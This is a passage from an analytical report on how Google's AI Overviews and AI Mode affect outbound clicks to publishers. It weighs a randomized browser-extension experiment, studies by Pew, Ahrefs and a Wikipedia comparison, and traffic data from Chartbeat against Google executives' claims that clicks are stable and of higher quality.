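The doubling for Preferred Sources is the only click figure Google gave in any of these announcements. For the others, it made claims without numbers or reported no results. Abu-Fadel (2026) noted in *Google adds more inline links across AI Search* that in October Google gave no click-through data for the new placements and did not explain how it would judge their success. Google said only that it would keep refining them "based on what works best".

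Google must have more detailed results than these, because it needed click data to train a model that predicts where people want to click and to find that labels on subscriptions attract more clicks. It may have good reasons to keep some results private, since a test on a small group of users can mislead and competitors would like to see the numbers. But without those results, publishers can't tell why Google keeps changing the design. Frequent changes could mean that it is trying to send readers to websites, or that it wants something new to show its critics every few months. When Schwartz asked for click data in October, Google told him it would "introduce additional metrics over time".

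## How much traffic do AI summaries take from websites?

In a randomized experiment in early 2026, people clicked through to other websites about 40% less often when Google showed them an AI Overview than when a browser extension hid it. That figure covers only searches that produce a summary, and across all searches, clicks fell by a little under one fifth. Many publishers report larger losses of search traffic, but AI Overviews are only one of the causes.

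### An experiment with the summaries hidden

AI Overviews appear most often on questions, and people might click less on those searches even without a summary, because a line or two is often enough to answer a question. Comparing clicks on searches with and without summaries could therefore overstate the summaries' effect. Agarwal and Sen (2026) avoided this problem in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic* by randomly assigning who saw the summaries.

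The researchers recruited people in the United States through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Participants had to use Google as their main search engine and Chrome as their only browser, and they installed an extension on their desktop computers that recorded searches, clicks and scrolling. The extension first checked the previous 20 days of their browsing history so that the researchers could exclude people who rarely used Google or used the computer mainly for surveys. The researchers followed the remaining 1,065 people for up to two weeks each between 7 January and 10 February 2026.

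The extension randomly assigned 396 of them to a control group that saw Google as usual. For another 374, it removed every AI Overview as the page loaded and moved the other results up to fill the gap. The remaining 295 got AI Mode for every search. The extension also recorded when Google was about to show a summary, so the researchers could compare the first two groups on the same kind of search. More than 95% of the people in those groups noticed no change to Google or weren't sure, so few could have guessed the study's purpose and changed their behavior because of it.

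Together, the two groups made 70,132 searches, and Google produced an AI Overview for about 42% of them.

| Agarwal and Sen, April 2026 version | Google as usual | AI Overviews hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Outbound clicks per search, where Google produced an AI Overview | 0.38 | 0.61 |
| Zero-click searches, where Google produced an AI Overview | 72% | 54% |
| Outbound clicks per search, where it did not | 0.63 | 0.66 |
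| Zero-click searches, where it did not | 50% | 47% |
| Outbound clicks per search, all searches | 0.52 | 0.64 |
| Zero-click searches, all searches | 60% | 50% |

For every 100 searches with a summary, people made 38 clicks to outside sites, compared with 61 without the summary. The 38 include clicks on the source links inside the summary, so the drop already accounts for the visitors those links send.

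The middle rows are a check on the method. Where Google produced no AI Overview, the extension had nothing to hide, so the two groups should have behaved alike. The small differences between them are within the range of chance.

Clicks on ads did not change either, although people clicked on ads so rarely that the experiment could have missed a small effect. People with AI Overviews did not search noticeably more. They averaged 98 searches each over the two weeks, about five more than the group without summaries, and that difference could easily be chance. A large increase in searches might have made up for the fewer clicks per search.

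### One gap, several percentages

AI Overviews cut clicks from 0.61 to 0.38, a drop of 38%. Hiding them raised clicks by about 60%, because the same 0.23 difference is a larger share of 0.38. Both percentages are correct, but the effect sounds larger in a headline that uses the second. The increase in zero-click searches can also be reported in two ways. They rose from 54% to 72%, which is 18 percentage points, but the paper also describes this as a rise of 33%, because 18 is a third of 54.

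The June 2026 revision of the study, *The Impact of Google AI Overviews on Publisher Traffic and User Experience*, reports a 39.8% fall in clicks and a 34.5% rise in zero-click searches. According to PPC Land, it has the same 1,065 participants but counts 68,089 searches instead of 70,132. Searches with a summary now average 0.37 clicks and have a 73% zero-click rate, compared with 0.62 clicks and 54% for those without. These figures differ very little from the earlier version's. More usefully, the revision adds a breakdown by type of search and measurements of what people did after they clicked, which bear on Google's argument about the quality of visits.

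The loss was clearest for informational searches, in which people want to learn something. These made up 71% of the total, and hiding the summary added 0.26 clicks per search. The researchers found no clear effect for searches aimed at reaching a particular site, or at buying or doing something, but those groups were too small to rule out a modest one. The gardening magazine from the earlier examples depends on informational searches, so it has much more to lose than a bank whose customers type its name into Google.

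Over all searches in the table, users averaged 0.52 clicks with AI Overviews and 0.64 without, a fall of about 19%. Part of that gap comes from searches that had no summary in either group, where the difference was probably chance. If the control group had made 0.61 clicks on its searches with a summary and everything else had stayed the same, its average would have been 0.62, and the fall would have been about 16%. A fall of 16% to 19% is therefore a fair estimate for desktop users like these, as long as Google shows summaries on about two fifths of their searches.

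*Free to Leave, Choosing to Stay* (Liu, 2026) cites an estimate by Similarweb, a web-analytics company, that 43% of US searches had an AI Overview by mid-2026, up from 15% a year earlier. This is close to the experiment's 42% and far above the 13.7% for Xu and colleagues' trending queries. If summaries keep reducing clicks to websites by 40% on the searches where they appear, and Google shows them on 60% of searches, the overall loss will be nearly a quarter.

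### The top of the page

More than 80% of the AI Overviews in the experiment appeared at the top of the page, and these accounted for nearly all of the effect. For summaries at the top, people made 0.32 clicks per search when the summary was shown and 0.60 when the extension hid it. For summaries further down, they made 0.68 clicks with the summary and 0.69 without it. Agarwal and Sen describe the difference at the top as an 88% increase in clicks when the summary is hidden. This is equivalent to a 47% fall when the summary is shown, which is calculated the same way as the 38% figure.

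The first organic result received 0.12 clicks per search with a summary above it, compared with 0.23 without one, a loss of about half. The invented gardening magazine also lost half its clicks on searches with AI Overviews, which is a reasonable guess for a site that ranks first. Sites lower on the page lost fewer visits because they received fewer to begin with.

The experiment doesn't show that moving every summary down the page would give websites their visitors back, because Google chose where each summary appeared. Google may put a summary lower when it expects people to want a website, in which case they would have clicked anyway. Separating the two explanations would require moving the same summaries up and down at random. In *Quantifying the impact of AI Overviews on outbound clicks*, Agarwal told Seufert that Google could also let users choose whether to open a summary, but he doubted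 that Google would do this or move summaries down without regulation.

### Were searchers worse off without summaries?

After the two weeks, and after paying participants their bonus, the researchers asked them to rate Google from one to five. People who had gone without AI Overviews were just as satisfied as the control group, and gave the same ratings for the quality of information and how easily they found it. The averages were all around four. Agarwal and Sen conclude that the summaries divert traffic from publishers without measurably improving the search experience.

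The survey could have missed a small benefit. Agarwal conceded in the same interview that a summary might make a search slightly more convenient without anyone remembering it two weeks later. People were also rating Google as a whole, and fewer than half their searches had produced a summary, which would dilute any benefit. The survey could detect a large difference, since the AI Mode group gave ratings about one point lower. The result is therefore good evidence that people don't miss AI Overviews much when they disappear, but weaker evidence that the summaries save them no effort, because many people read one and stopped there.

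### The AI Mode group

People in the third group, who used AI Mode, made 0.36 outbound clicks per search, compared with 0.52 for ordinary Google and 0.64 for Google without AI Overviews. Seven in ten of their searches ended without a click to an outside site. Taken at face value, these figures mean that AI Mode sends websites 31% fewer clicks per search than ordinary Google, and 44% fewer than Google without AI Overviews.

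Agarwal and Sen call this part exploratory, mainly because so many people uninstalled the extension or added a second one that forced Google to show plain web results. Those who most wanted websites were probably the most likely to leave, and if so, the people who remained would have clicked less than average in any version of Google. The counting method has the opposite effect, because the researchers treated a whole conversation as one search and added up all the clicks in it. AI Mode's figure would be even lower if they had counted each follow-up question separately.

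The group also had to use AI Mode for every search, even when looking for a site they already knew. People who choose AI Mode presumably do so when they want an explanation, so the 0.36 figure doesn't describe their behavior well. It does give an idea of what could happen if Google made AI Mode the default.

### How far the experiment applies

The experiment left out phones, where most searches take place. An AI Overview fills more of a small screen and pushes the organic results further down, so the loss could be larger there, but desktop data can't show whether it is. People who do paid studies may also search differently from other Americans. The researchers finished collecting data a week before Google announced its hover pop-ups, so their figures mostly reflect the older link design.

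Other features of the study support its main result. Agarwal and Sen registered their plan, *AI Summaries and Online Search Behavior* (2026), before the experiment started, and it included the comparison by position. They hoped for about 1,500 participants but calculated that around 125 per group would be enough to detect a five-percentage-point change in clicks. After the first two weeks, they swapped the two main groups, so people who had gone without summaries now saw them, and Sen told Seufert that the results were consistent. Liu also cites a second randomized experiment, by Wang and colleagues, which again found a fall of about 40%.

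### Comparing searches with and without a summary

Researchers at the Pew Research Center could not control what people saw, but their sample was more representative. Their study, *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026), used the browsing records of 900 American adults for March 2025. The polling company Ipsos had recruited them by postal address so that the panel would resemble the population. The participants made 68,879 different searches, about 18% of which produced an AI Overview.

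Panelists clicked on a search result in 8% of their visits to pages with an AI Overview and in 15% of their visits to pages without one. The click rate was 47% lower on pages with a summary, but the researchers don't claim that the summaries caused the difference. Panelists also ended their browsing session more often after seeing a summary (26% compared with 16%).

The gap remained when the researchers accounted for the length of the query, whether it was a question, whether it contained both a noun and a verb, and how often each person tended to click. They couldn't account for what a person wanted from the search. They also collected the results pages on 10 and 11 April, up to six weeks after the searches, and some pages must have gained or lost a summary by then. This would put some searches in the wrong group, which would usually make the difference between the groups look smaller. Google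 rejected the study as relying on "a flawed methodology and skewed queryset", according to PPC Land.

The experiment suggests that the main problem, that searches with a summary may differ from those without one, has little effect on the estimate. With AI Overviews hidden, people made an average of 0.61 clicks per search when Google had written a summary and 0.66 when it hadn't. In the control group, which saw the summaries, the averages were 0.38 and 0.63. This plain comparison gives a fall of 40%, almost the same as the 38% from the random comparison.

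This makes it unlikely that the choice of searches explains the whole gap. It doesn't prove that Pew's 47% is right, because in March 2025 Google showed summaries on fewer searches, which may have been the easiest to answer.

### Comparing the same searches over time

The most widely quoted industry figure comes from Ahrefs, which sells search-optimization software. *AI Overviews Reduce Clicks by 58%* (Law, 2026) compared 150,000 search phrases that showed an AI Overview in December 2025 with 150,000 informational phrases that didn't. Ahrefs used Search Console data to calculate how often desktop users clicked on the first organic result for each group in December 2023, before AI Overviews launched, and in December 2025.

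| Click-through rate of the first organic result | December 2023 | December 2025 | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phrases with an AI Overview by December 2025 | 7.3% | 1.6% | 78% |
| Informational phrases without one | 7.6% | 3.9% | 49% |

Clicks fell by half even where there was no summary, so Law couldn't attribute the full 78% drop to AI Overviews. He assumed that without them, the first group's click rate would have fallen in the same proportion as the second's, from 7.3% to about 3.7%. The actual rate of 1.6% is 58% below that estimate.

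Law then writes that Google now "keeps" 58 of every 100 clicks a top page could historically earn, but his own numbers don't support this. Of every 100 clicks in 2023, 78 have gone, and by his method AI Overviews account for only about 30 of those. The 58% is the share AI Overviews took of the clicks that would have been left after the general decline.

The estimate depends on the assumption that both groups would have lost clicks at the same rate without the summaries. Google summarizes topics it can answer well, and those may have been losing clicks faster for other reasons, such as people asking chatbots instead. If so, 58% is too high. Ahrefs also benefits commercially when website owners worry about their traffic, although it explains its calculation in enough detail for others to check. The experiment found a loss of about 48% for the first result when the summary was on top, so Ahrefs'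 figure looks somewhat high but not unreasonable.

An earlier Ahrefs study, from April 2025, estimated the loss at 34.5%. The increase in zero-click searches in Agarwal and Sen's revision is also 34.5%, but this is a coincidence.

### Wikipedia in several languages

A website's total search traffic should fall by less than these click rates, because many of its visitors come from searches without a summary. *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan, 2026) measured the effect on total search traffic for Wikipedia, which publishes data on how many readers reach each article from search engines. Google launched AI Overviews first in the United States, which has many readers of English Wikipedia but far fewer of the German and French editions. If AI Overviews reduce visits, the English version of an article should have lost search visitors compared with its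 German and French versions.

The researchers matched around 500,000 English articles with their German versions and around 530,000 with their French versions. From May 2024, search visits to the English articles fell by 5.45% relative to the German versions and 4.82% relative to the French versions. The researchers estimate the loss at about 100 million visits a month.

The first version of this study, from February 2026, gave a much higher figure of about 15%, which Xu and colleagues and others have repeated. That version used all page views, not just those from search, and compared English articles with Hindi, Indonesian, Japanese and Portuguese ones. It also compared absolute numbers of views.

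That last choice matters a lot because English articles have far more views to lose. The average English article in the sample fell from 1,458 views a day to 1,216, a drop of 242, or 17%. The average Hindi article fell from 117 to 72, a drop of only 45 views, but 38% of its total. In absolute numbers, the decline in the smaller editions was small compared with the English one, so the method attributed nearly all of the English decline to AI Overviews. The current version compares proportional changes in visits from search, which makes its 5% figure more believable.

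Even so, the estimate depends on the comparison language. With Japanese articles and a shorter period, the new method gives 16.5%. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan put less weight on that result because the audience of Japanese Wikipedia differs more from the audiences of the German and French editions. They also tested whether their finding would hold if English traffic had been drifting away from the other languages for unrelated reasons. It holds if the drift was up to 40% of the largest change before the launch for German, or 35% for French. If the drift was as large as that earlier change, they could not rule out that AI Overviews had no effect. The direction of their finding fits the experiments, but the exact percentage is uncertain.

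A 5% loss for Wikipedia is compatible with a 38% loss on searches with a summary. Suppose 40% of English Wikipedia's search visitors are in the United States, and a third of their searches showed an AI Overview. A 38% fall on those searches would reduce Wikipedia's search traffic by 5%. These shares are illustrative, because the researchers couldn't see which searches had a summary. The count leaves out the further articles readers would have opened once on the site.

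### What publishers see in their own traffic

Chartbeat, which measures traffic for publishers, found that visits from Google Search fell by about 34% in a year, according to Briefly's *Google's AI Referalls Tank, Sending Far Less Traffic to Online Publishers*. The drop varied greatly by publisher size.

| Publishers in Chartbeat's data | Fall in search traffic |
|---|---|
| Small | About 60% |
| Mid-sized | About 47% |
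| Large | 22% |

One possible reason is that people often search for a large newspaper by name, and the experiment found no clear effect on searches for a particular site. A small site is more likely to depend on people who search with a question and don't already know the site. But Chartbeat only counts visits, so its figures would also include visitors a small publisher lost because it dropped from third to thirteenth in the organic results or published half as many articles.

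Digital Content Next, a trade body for premium publishers in the United States, found a median year-on-year fall of 10% in its members' Google Search visits over eight weeks in mid-2025, according to Xu and colleagues. Twice as many publishers lost traffic as gained it. In Britain, the PPA told the CMA that many magazine brands' click-through rates had fallen by 10% to 25% in a year even where their rankings were stable, Digiday reported. This is more informative than a count of visits because the stable rankings show that those sites weren't simply losing their places to competitors. However, both trade bodies were campaigning on the issue, and members with bad news had the most reason to come forward.

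The cases newspapers report tend to be extreme, and the figures can differ between sources. Xu and colleagues write that The Planet D, a travel blog, shut down after AI Overviews arrived and its traffic fell by 90%. UCLA Anderson Review, a business school's magazine, says the blog lost half its traffic in 2024. Both figures may be right for different periods, but neither source says how much of the loss the summaries caused.

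### Why the figures differ

Most of the disagreement disappears once each percentage has its proper label.

| Source | Fall | In what |
|---|---|---|
| Agarwal and Sen, June version | 39.8% | Clicks to all outside sites, on searches with an AI Overview |
| Agarwal and Sen, April version | 16–19% | Clicks to all outside sites, on all searches |
| Chapekis and colleagues | 47% | Share of visits to results pages that led to a click on a result |
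| Law | 58% | Click-through rate of the first organic result |
| Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan | About 5% | Search visits to English Wikipedia from all countries |
| Chartbeat, in Briefly | About 34% | Google Search visits to its customers, whatever the cause |

Several of these measures can apply to one site at once and give different figures. Suppose the gardening magazine ranks first for everything and loses half its clicks wherever Google shows an AI Overview. If those searches used to bring in 40% of its visits from Google, its Google traffic falls by 20%. Since 600 of its 1,000 daily visits came from Google, its total traffic falls by 12%. The magazine could then cite a 50% loss while Google said the site had kept 88% of its visits, and both would be correct.

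Zero-click rates are even harder to compare. In the experiment, the rate for searches with an AI Overview was 72%. *The Rise of AI Search* (Aral, Li and Zuo, 2026) cites a median of 80%, compared with 60% for searches without a summary. AdExchanger reported that Semrush found a rate of 38% for search phrases with AI Overviews in October 2025, down from more than 45% that January.

AdExchanger took the decline as a sign that people might be clicking more as they get used to AI answers. The decline could also have come from Google adding summaries to new kinds of search during the year. If people click more in those searches, the average falls even when nobody has changed their habits. The experiment avoids this problem because it compares the same kinds of search over the same weeks.

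### Other causes of falling traffic

The spread of AI Overviews is too small to explain the 34% fall Chartbeat reported by itself, at least for an average site. Similarweb estimates that the share of US searches with a summary rose from 15% to 43% in a year. If each summary removes 40% of the clicks, then for every 100 clicks websites would get without summaries, the number they received would have fallen from 94 to 83, or by 12%. News publishers could lose more if Google summarizes their subjects more often than average, but they would have to be very unusual for AI Overviews to account for the whole 34%.

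Some of the decline began before the summaries. Business Insider's search traffic fell by 55% between April 2022 and April 2025, according to UCLA Anderson Review, but AI Overviews weren't available to the US public for the first two of those three years. Ahrefs' phrases without an AI Overview also lost half their clicks in two years, which suggests that something besides the summaries was reducing clicks.

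Chatbots are one possible cause of lost traffic. OpenAI opened ChatGPT's search feature to paying subscribers in October 2024, to other registered users in December, and to everyone in February 2025. Shi, Gu and Zhu (2026) used these dates in *AI Search as an Information Intermediary* and found that conventional searches fell 9.4% as access widened, PPC Land reported. Websites usually lose traffic when someone moves a question from Google to ChatGPT, because only 5.4% of ChatGPT sessions lead to a visit to another site, compared with 31.1% of Google queries, according to figures from the same study in Liu.

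*The Impact of AI Search on the Online Content Ecosystem* (Zhang, Cui and Zhang, 2026) found that AI Overviews increased activity in Reddit communities built around personal experience, though the gain shrank after Google introduced AI Mode. People who read a summary of other people's experiences with a weedkiller may want to join the discussion, but a page that only states the right dose offers them nothing more once Google has quoted it. The average fall of 40% therefore probably includes some sites that gain and others that lose much more.

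Chatbots also make it harder to know what would have happened if Google had never launched AI Overviews. The experiment measured what people did when summaries disappeared for two weeks without their noticing, not how many would have left Google for ChatGPT over several years if Google had kept its old list of links. Seufert, who has long criticized Google's strategy, said people at the company had defended the summaries to him on these grounds, asking what else they could have done with their business under threat. If they are right, some of the clicks that AI Overviews removed would have disappeared anyway, and the long-run damage would be smaller than 40% per summary, but no study has measured by how much.

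## How does Google explain the lost clicks?

Google denies that websites as a whole have lost clicks. Its executives say Search sends out about as many as before, that AI Overviews mainly remove visits that would have ended almost at once, and that traffic is moving from large publishers to a wider range of sites. Agarwal and Sen's experiment gives good reason to doubt the claim about short visits. Total clicks may well be stable, and traffic may be spreading out, but Google hasn't published the figures needed to check either claim.

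### Stable total clicks

Robby Stein said at the Reuters NEXT conference in New York in December 2025 that Google sends out billions of clicks every day and that "the outbound clicks are largely stable", the Cyprus Mail reported. He added that people now search in new ways, such as with a phone camera or a long question, and that "the pie is growing very, very fast".

Liz Reid, who heads Google Search, had made the case at more length that August. She conceded that someone who asks when the next full moon is may read the answer and not click. But she argued that AI Overviews lead people to search more and show them more links, which gives websites more chances to get a click. She described total organic clicks as "relatively stable" from one year to the next. Reports of dramatic declines, she wrote, often relied on flawed methods, isolated examples, or losses that predated Google's AI features.

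To confirm this, Google would have to publish its total outbound clicks and searches for each month of the past few years, and its definition of a click. It has published none of these. Pixel Envy's *Google Says A.I. Search Is Just Great* pointed out that Google never explained what "relatively stable" means, so the phrase could cover a fall of several percent. Reid also said videos were among the content gaining traffic, but did not say whether a click to YouTube, which Google owns, counts as a click to a website.

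In July 2026 Nick Fox, another Google executive, repeated Pichai's claim that AI features generate billions of clicks a week. Outsiders can't verify that weekly figure or Google's daily one, as Southern (2026) noted in *Google Puts A Number On AI Search Clicks, Without The Data*.

### How stable clicks and steep losses can both be true

The number of searches could grow by a fifth in a year while each search produces fewer clicks and people start to prefer different sites.

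| Invented example | Year 1 | Year 2 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searches | 1,000 | 1,200 | +20% |
| Outbound clicks per search | 0.60 | 0.50 | −17% |
| Total outbound clicks | 600 | 600 | None |
| Clicks to established publishers | 300 | 210 | −30% |
| Clicks to forums and video sites | 120 | 180 | +50% |
| Clicks to all other sites | 180 | 210 | +17% |

Google can truthfully say that clicks are stable, and established publishers can truthfully say that Google sends them 30% fewer readers.

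Stable clicks wouldn't prove that AI Overviews are harmless, either. If the summaries caused the whole drop in clicks per search but none of the extra searches, websites would have received 720 clicks in the second year without the summaries. If the summaries also caused half of the extra searches, that figure would be 660. Websites lose clicks to the summaries under either assumption, even though the total number of clicks from Google hasn't changed.

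Searches would have to grow by about 13% in a year to offset the spread of AI Overviews, as Similarweb estimates it. That is possible. Sundar Pichai said the number of queries reached an all-time high in the first quarter of 2026, according to Search Engine Journal, but a record could mean growth of 1% or of 20%.

Google says the summaries create some of this growth. On its earnings call for the second quarter of 2025, it credited AI Overviews with an increase of over 10% in the kinds of queries that show them, Search Engine Journal reported. The experiment doesn't rule out that figure, because its margin of error for the effect of summaries ranges from about 12 fewer searches per person to 22 more.

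However, a 10% increase would not make up for the lost clicks, because people would have to make about 60% more of these searches to do that. Agarwal and Sen also counted each person's clicks over the full two weeks, which takes any extra searching into account. On searches for which Google produced a summary, people who saw it made an average of 16 clicks to outside sites, and people who didn't see it made between 23 and 24. Two weeks is too short to show whether people gradually come to rely on Google for more of their questions, so the long-term loss could be smaller.

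Reid has used the same argument about advertising. In October 2025 she said that some queries get fewer ad clicks but that people search more, which keeps ad revenue "relatively stable", according to Search Engine Land's *Google's Liz Reid on AI Overviews*. She also said that AI Overviews don't reduce the need to buy things. This makes the argument stronger for advertisers than for publishers, because someone who reads a summary about weedy lawns still has to buy grass seed but can get most of the gardening magazine's advice without opening its article.

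### Better visits and "bounce clicks"

Google executives first called clicks from AI search "more highly qualified" at the Google Marketing Live event in May 2025. When somebody asked for the data, a representative replied that the company had "no data to share", according to Search Engine Journal. In August, Reid wrote that average click quality had risen and that Google was sending websites slightly more quality clicks than a year earlier.

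In October she told the Wall Street Journal that some of the clicks AI Overviews replaced were "bounce clicks", from people who opened a page and quickly returned to Google. She made a broader version of this claim on a Bloomberg podcast in April 2026. Search Engine Land's *Google's Liz Reid on AI search changes, query shifts, and AI slop* summarized her as saying that AI mostly cuts the clicks of people who open a page, grab a quick fact and leave.

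The idea is reasonable. Someone who only wants to know when to reseed her lawn opens the gardening magazine's page, reads "early autumn" and returns to the search results. If a summary answers her question instead, the magazine loses the income from one ad, but not a reader who might have opened a second article or subscribed.

Google could test this by hiding AI Overviews from a random group of users and comparing what the two groups do after they click. It probably already has, since Agarwal told Seufert that Google must have run such an experiment internally, on far more people than he and Sen could recruit. But Google has released no results, and Search Engine Journal noted that the company hadn't explained how it measures click quality.

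Agarwal and Sen added this comparison to their paper in June 2026. For searches where Google had written a summary, they used three measures to compare visits from the group that saw it with visits from the group that didn't. If the summaries mainly remove bounce clicks, visits should look worse in the group without summaries, because that group still makes the bounce clicks.

| Measure | Result |
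|---|---|
| Returns to the results page with the back button | About 4 in 10 in both groups |
| Bounces, meaning visits of under ten seconds with no further interaction | Roughly 18% |
| Total time on the site | No statistically significant difference |

None of the three measures differed significantly between the groups. The researchers concluded that this is "at odds with the view that AIOs primarily eliminate low-engagement website visits". The return figure covers only links that opened in the same tab. The figures come from Search Engine Journal's *Google AI Overviews Study Finds Lost Clicks Weren't Lower Quality*, and the definitions come from PPC Land.

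The result is far from what Reid's explanation predicts. Of every 62 clicks in the group without summaries, 25, or about two fifths, were extra clicks that a summary would have removed. If most of these had been bounces, they would have greatly raised that group's bounce rate.

| If this share of the extra visits had been bounces | The bounce rate without summaries would have been |
|---|---|
| 18%, the same as other visits | 18% |
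| 50% | 31% |
| 100% | 51% |

The published accounts don't give margins of error for these rates, so the groups may have differed by a few percentage points. But even if the true rate without summaries was 23%, five points higher than with them, only about 30% of the extra visits would have been bounces. The rest would have been longer or more active visits.

Reid said in October that some of the lost clicks were bounces, which is almost certainly true, since nearly a fifth of all visits are bounces. The experiment contradicts the stronger version of her claim, that the clicks AI Overviews remove are mostly bounces.

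The result also depends on what counts as a quick visit. A reader may take twenty seconds to close a cookie notice, scroll past an introduction and find the right month for reseeding. Reid would presumably call this grabbing a quick fact, but it lasts too long to count as a bounce in the experiment. Many such visits would lower the average time on site, and the researchers found no clear drop. However, they warn that time on site is hard to measure accurately. A tab left open over lunch can look like an hour of reading. The evidence is therefore stronger against the claim that the lost visits ended almost at once than against the claim that they were fairly short.

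### Why satisfaction was a weaker test

Before these results came out, Google's critics had to rely on the experiment's satisfaction survey. Search Engine Journal argued in May 2026 that if AI Overviews mainly spared people low-value visits, people should have noticed a difference without the overviews, and they didn't.

That argument was weak, because a satisfaction rating doesn't measure what happened on a website. People might be as happy with a summary as with a long article, in which case their rating would be the same whether the summary had replaced a three-second visit or a ten-minute one. Reid's claim is about what people do after they click, which the click-quality comparison measures directly.

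It also counts against the News/Media Alliance's argument that only the most interested readers still click after a summary. If that effect were large, visits should have been longer in the group with summaries, but the researchers couldn't detect a difference.

### Why Google might still see better clicks

Reid may still be reporting Google's data accurately. According to PPC Land, she has said that clicks from AI Overviews show greater intent to buy, and the experiment suggests one way the average click could come to look more valuable. Google produced summaries for 53% of informational searches but only 6% of searches in which people wanted to buy or do something, so the lost clicks come mainly from people who weren't looking to buy.

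Suppose 100 visits include 60 from people with questions, who buy nothing, and 40 from shoppers, four of whom buy something. The purchase rate is 4%. If summaries remove 20 of the visits from people with questions, the rate rises to 5% with no additional purchases. Google could interpret the higher rate as an improvement in click quality. A shop would lose little, but the gardening magazine, which depends on people with questions, would have fewer readers, and the remaining ones would be no more valuable to it than before.

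The experiment did not measure publishers' revenue. But if visits had become about 1.7 times as valuable, as the magazine needed in the first example, people would probably have stayed longer or returned to Google less often.

### Traffic moving to other sites

Arun Venkataraman, who leads Google's research partnerships with the news industry, gave a different explanation in London on 12 February 2026. He said Google's internal data showed that referrals from search hadn't fallen, but that they were going to "more disparate" sources. According to Tobitt, he argued that charts of falling traffic such as Chartbeat's covered a limited number of publishers or a particular market, and that some of the traffic they showed as lost might be going to emerging news sources. In August 2025, Reid had described a similar change, saying that people were turning to forums, videos, podcasts and first-person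 posts.

Google could support this without naming any site by showing how clicks divided between large and small sites, or between old and new ones, in each of the past few years. So far it has given no such breakdown.

Venkataraman has a point about Chartbeat, which measures traffic only for its own customers. When a reader switches from a newspaper to a new local newsletter, the data shows the newspaper's loss but may miss the newsletter's gain. However, if readers were simply moving from large publishers to small ones, the small publishers in Chartbeat's data should have done better than the large ones, and they did much worse. His explanation works only if most of the gains went to sites outside Chartbeat's data.

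Some probably did. Zhang and colleagues found that AI Overviews increased activity in some Reddit communities, which fits Reid's account of people seeking out forums. The finding fits Venkataraman's account less well, because a shift from thousands of small blogs to one very large site would concentrate traffic.

Neither version can explain the fall in clicks that Agarwal and Sen measured. They counted clicks to every outside site, so a reader who chose a forum over a newspaper still added one click to the total. A change in readers' tastes may still explain why one site loses more clicks than another.

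By November 2026 Reid was speaking more openly about which sites are at risk. She said in an interview that "people don't want purely AI, they want AI and the web", and gave examples of websites that AI can easily replace and others that it can't (Schwartz, 2026, *Google Says Users Don't Just Want AI*). By that standard, the gardening magazine's page on when to reseed would be easier to replace than a columnist's diary of her own failed lawn. This is a plausible prediction of who will lose readers, but the summary still depends on somebody publishing the reseeding date, and the page that does so now earns less.

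### Click data at last

On 1 December 2026, site owners learned that Google was adding clicks and click-through rates for AI Overviews and AI Mode to Search Console, as Southern (2026) reported in *Google Search Console Now Shows Clicks From AI Overviews & AI Mode*. Google also claimed that half of the sites that appear in its AI search features every day have a higher click-through rate there than in Search overall.

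This is more specific than anything Google had said before, and site owners can compare it with their own figures. The first comparisons were less favorable. *Google has revealed its AI click data. Here's what I found* (Wilson-Beales, 2026) found that most of the several publishers' sites it examined had a lower click-through rate in AI features. Wilson-Beales stressed that his sites weren't a fair sample of the web and that Google could still be right. *Google AI CTR Was Less Than Half Of Web CTR* (Southern, 2026) reported that across ten sites, the combined rate for AI features was less than half the rate for web search. Other site owners reported rates that were the same or better, and *Google AI Mode & AI Overview Click Through Rates Aren't All Bad* (Schwartz, 2026) concluded that the rate depends on the query, the content, and whether the answer gives people a reason to click.

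These results don't contradict Google's figure, which implies that half of all sites don't do better in AI features. The figure also gives a tiny blog the same weight as a national newspaper, so it doesn't show whether most clicks go to sites that do well. AI Overviews sometimes contain a Top Stories box, and Wilson-Beales points out that Google's help pages don't specify whether clicks on those headlines count as AI clicks. If they do, some of news sites' good rates may come from ordinary news links inside a summary.

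The larger problem is that Google compares a site's click rate in AI features with its rate in Search overall. AI Overviews reduce clicks on the organic results below them, which lowers the overall rate and makes it easier for the AI features to beat. If the summaries cut the gardening magazine's overall rate from 4% to 2%, a 2.5% rate in AI features would put it in the half of sites that Google counts as successful, even though it now gets half as many clicks for every 1,000 times Google shows its links.

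## Did the new link design bring more clicks?

Nobody outside Google knows whether the February redesign brought websites more clicks. Google hasn't published results, and the separate data it now gives site owners starts three months after the launch. Earlier measurements suggest the redesign could have helped only to a limited extent. People clicked on so few source links under the old design that doubling those clicks would probably have recovered only about an eighth of the clicks websites lost to AI Overviews.

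### How often people clicked before

In March 2025, Chapekis and colleagues at the Pew Research Center found that their panelists clicked on a cited source in about 1% of visits to pages with an AI Overview. The researchers inferred these clicks from browsing histories, by checking whether the next address a person visited matched one of the first three links in the summary. Desktop pages highlighted at most three links unless the user asked for more.

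The 1% is a rough figure. The method missed anyone who opened the full list and chose the fifth source. It could also miss clicks because the researchers collected the results pages in April, when Google may have cited different pages from the ones a panelist saw in March. It may also have counted some clicks on organic results as clicks on citations, because many cited pages are also organic results and a browsing history doesn't show which of the two links somebody used.

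Agarwal and Sen's experiment, which ended a week before the redesign, provides a newer figure. In an article for ProMarket, they write that citations in AI Overviews generated "about 8% of all clicks", but they don't define "all clicks". If they mean clicks to outside sites on searches with a summary, there were 37 such clicks per 100 searches, and source links received about three of them. If they also include clicks on searches without a summary, source links received about ten clicks per 100 searches with a summary.

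Three is more likely because it fits the Pew data. Pew's panelists clicked on an ordinary search result in 8% of visits to pages with a summary and on a cited source in 1%, so source links got about one click in nine. Ten clicks out of 37 would be more than one in four. Pew's 1% is lower than three per 100 mainly because Pew recorded fewer clicks of every kind. It counted only what people did immediately after each visit to a results page, while the experiment added up all the clicks from a search.

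### What doubling the clicks would recover

AI Overviews reduced clicks to websites by 23 per 100 searches in the April version of the experiment and by 25 in the June version. Both figures already account for clicks on source links, so each additional click on those links reduces the loss by one.

| Source-link clicks per 100 searches with a summary | Clicks lost per 100 | Share of loss recovered if source-link clicks double | Increase needed to recover everything |
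|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (Pew) | 23 | 4% | 24 times as many |
| 3 (Agarwal and Sen, likelier reading) | 25 | 12% | 9 times as many |
| 10 (Agarwal and Sen, other reading) | 25 | 40% | 3.5 times as many |

The second row is the better guide because it comes from a single experiment. The first combines two studies carried out almost a year apart, with different participants and methods.

Doubling is a generous assumption for a change in how links look. Google has reported an increase of that size only for Preferred Sources, which also showed people their chosen sites more often.

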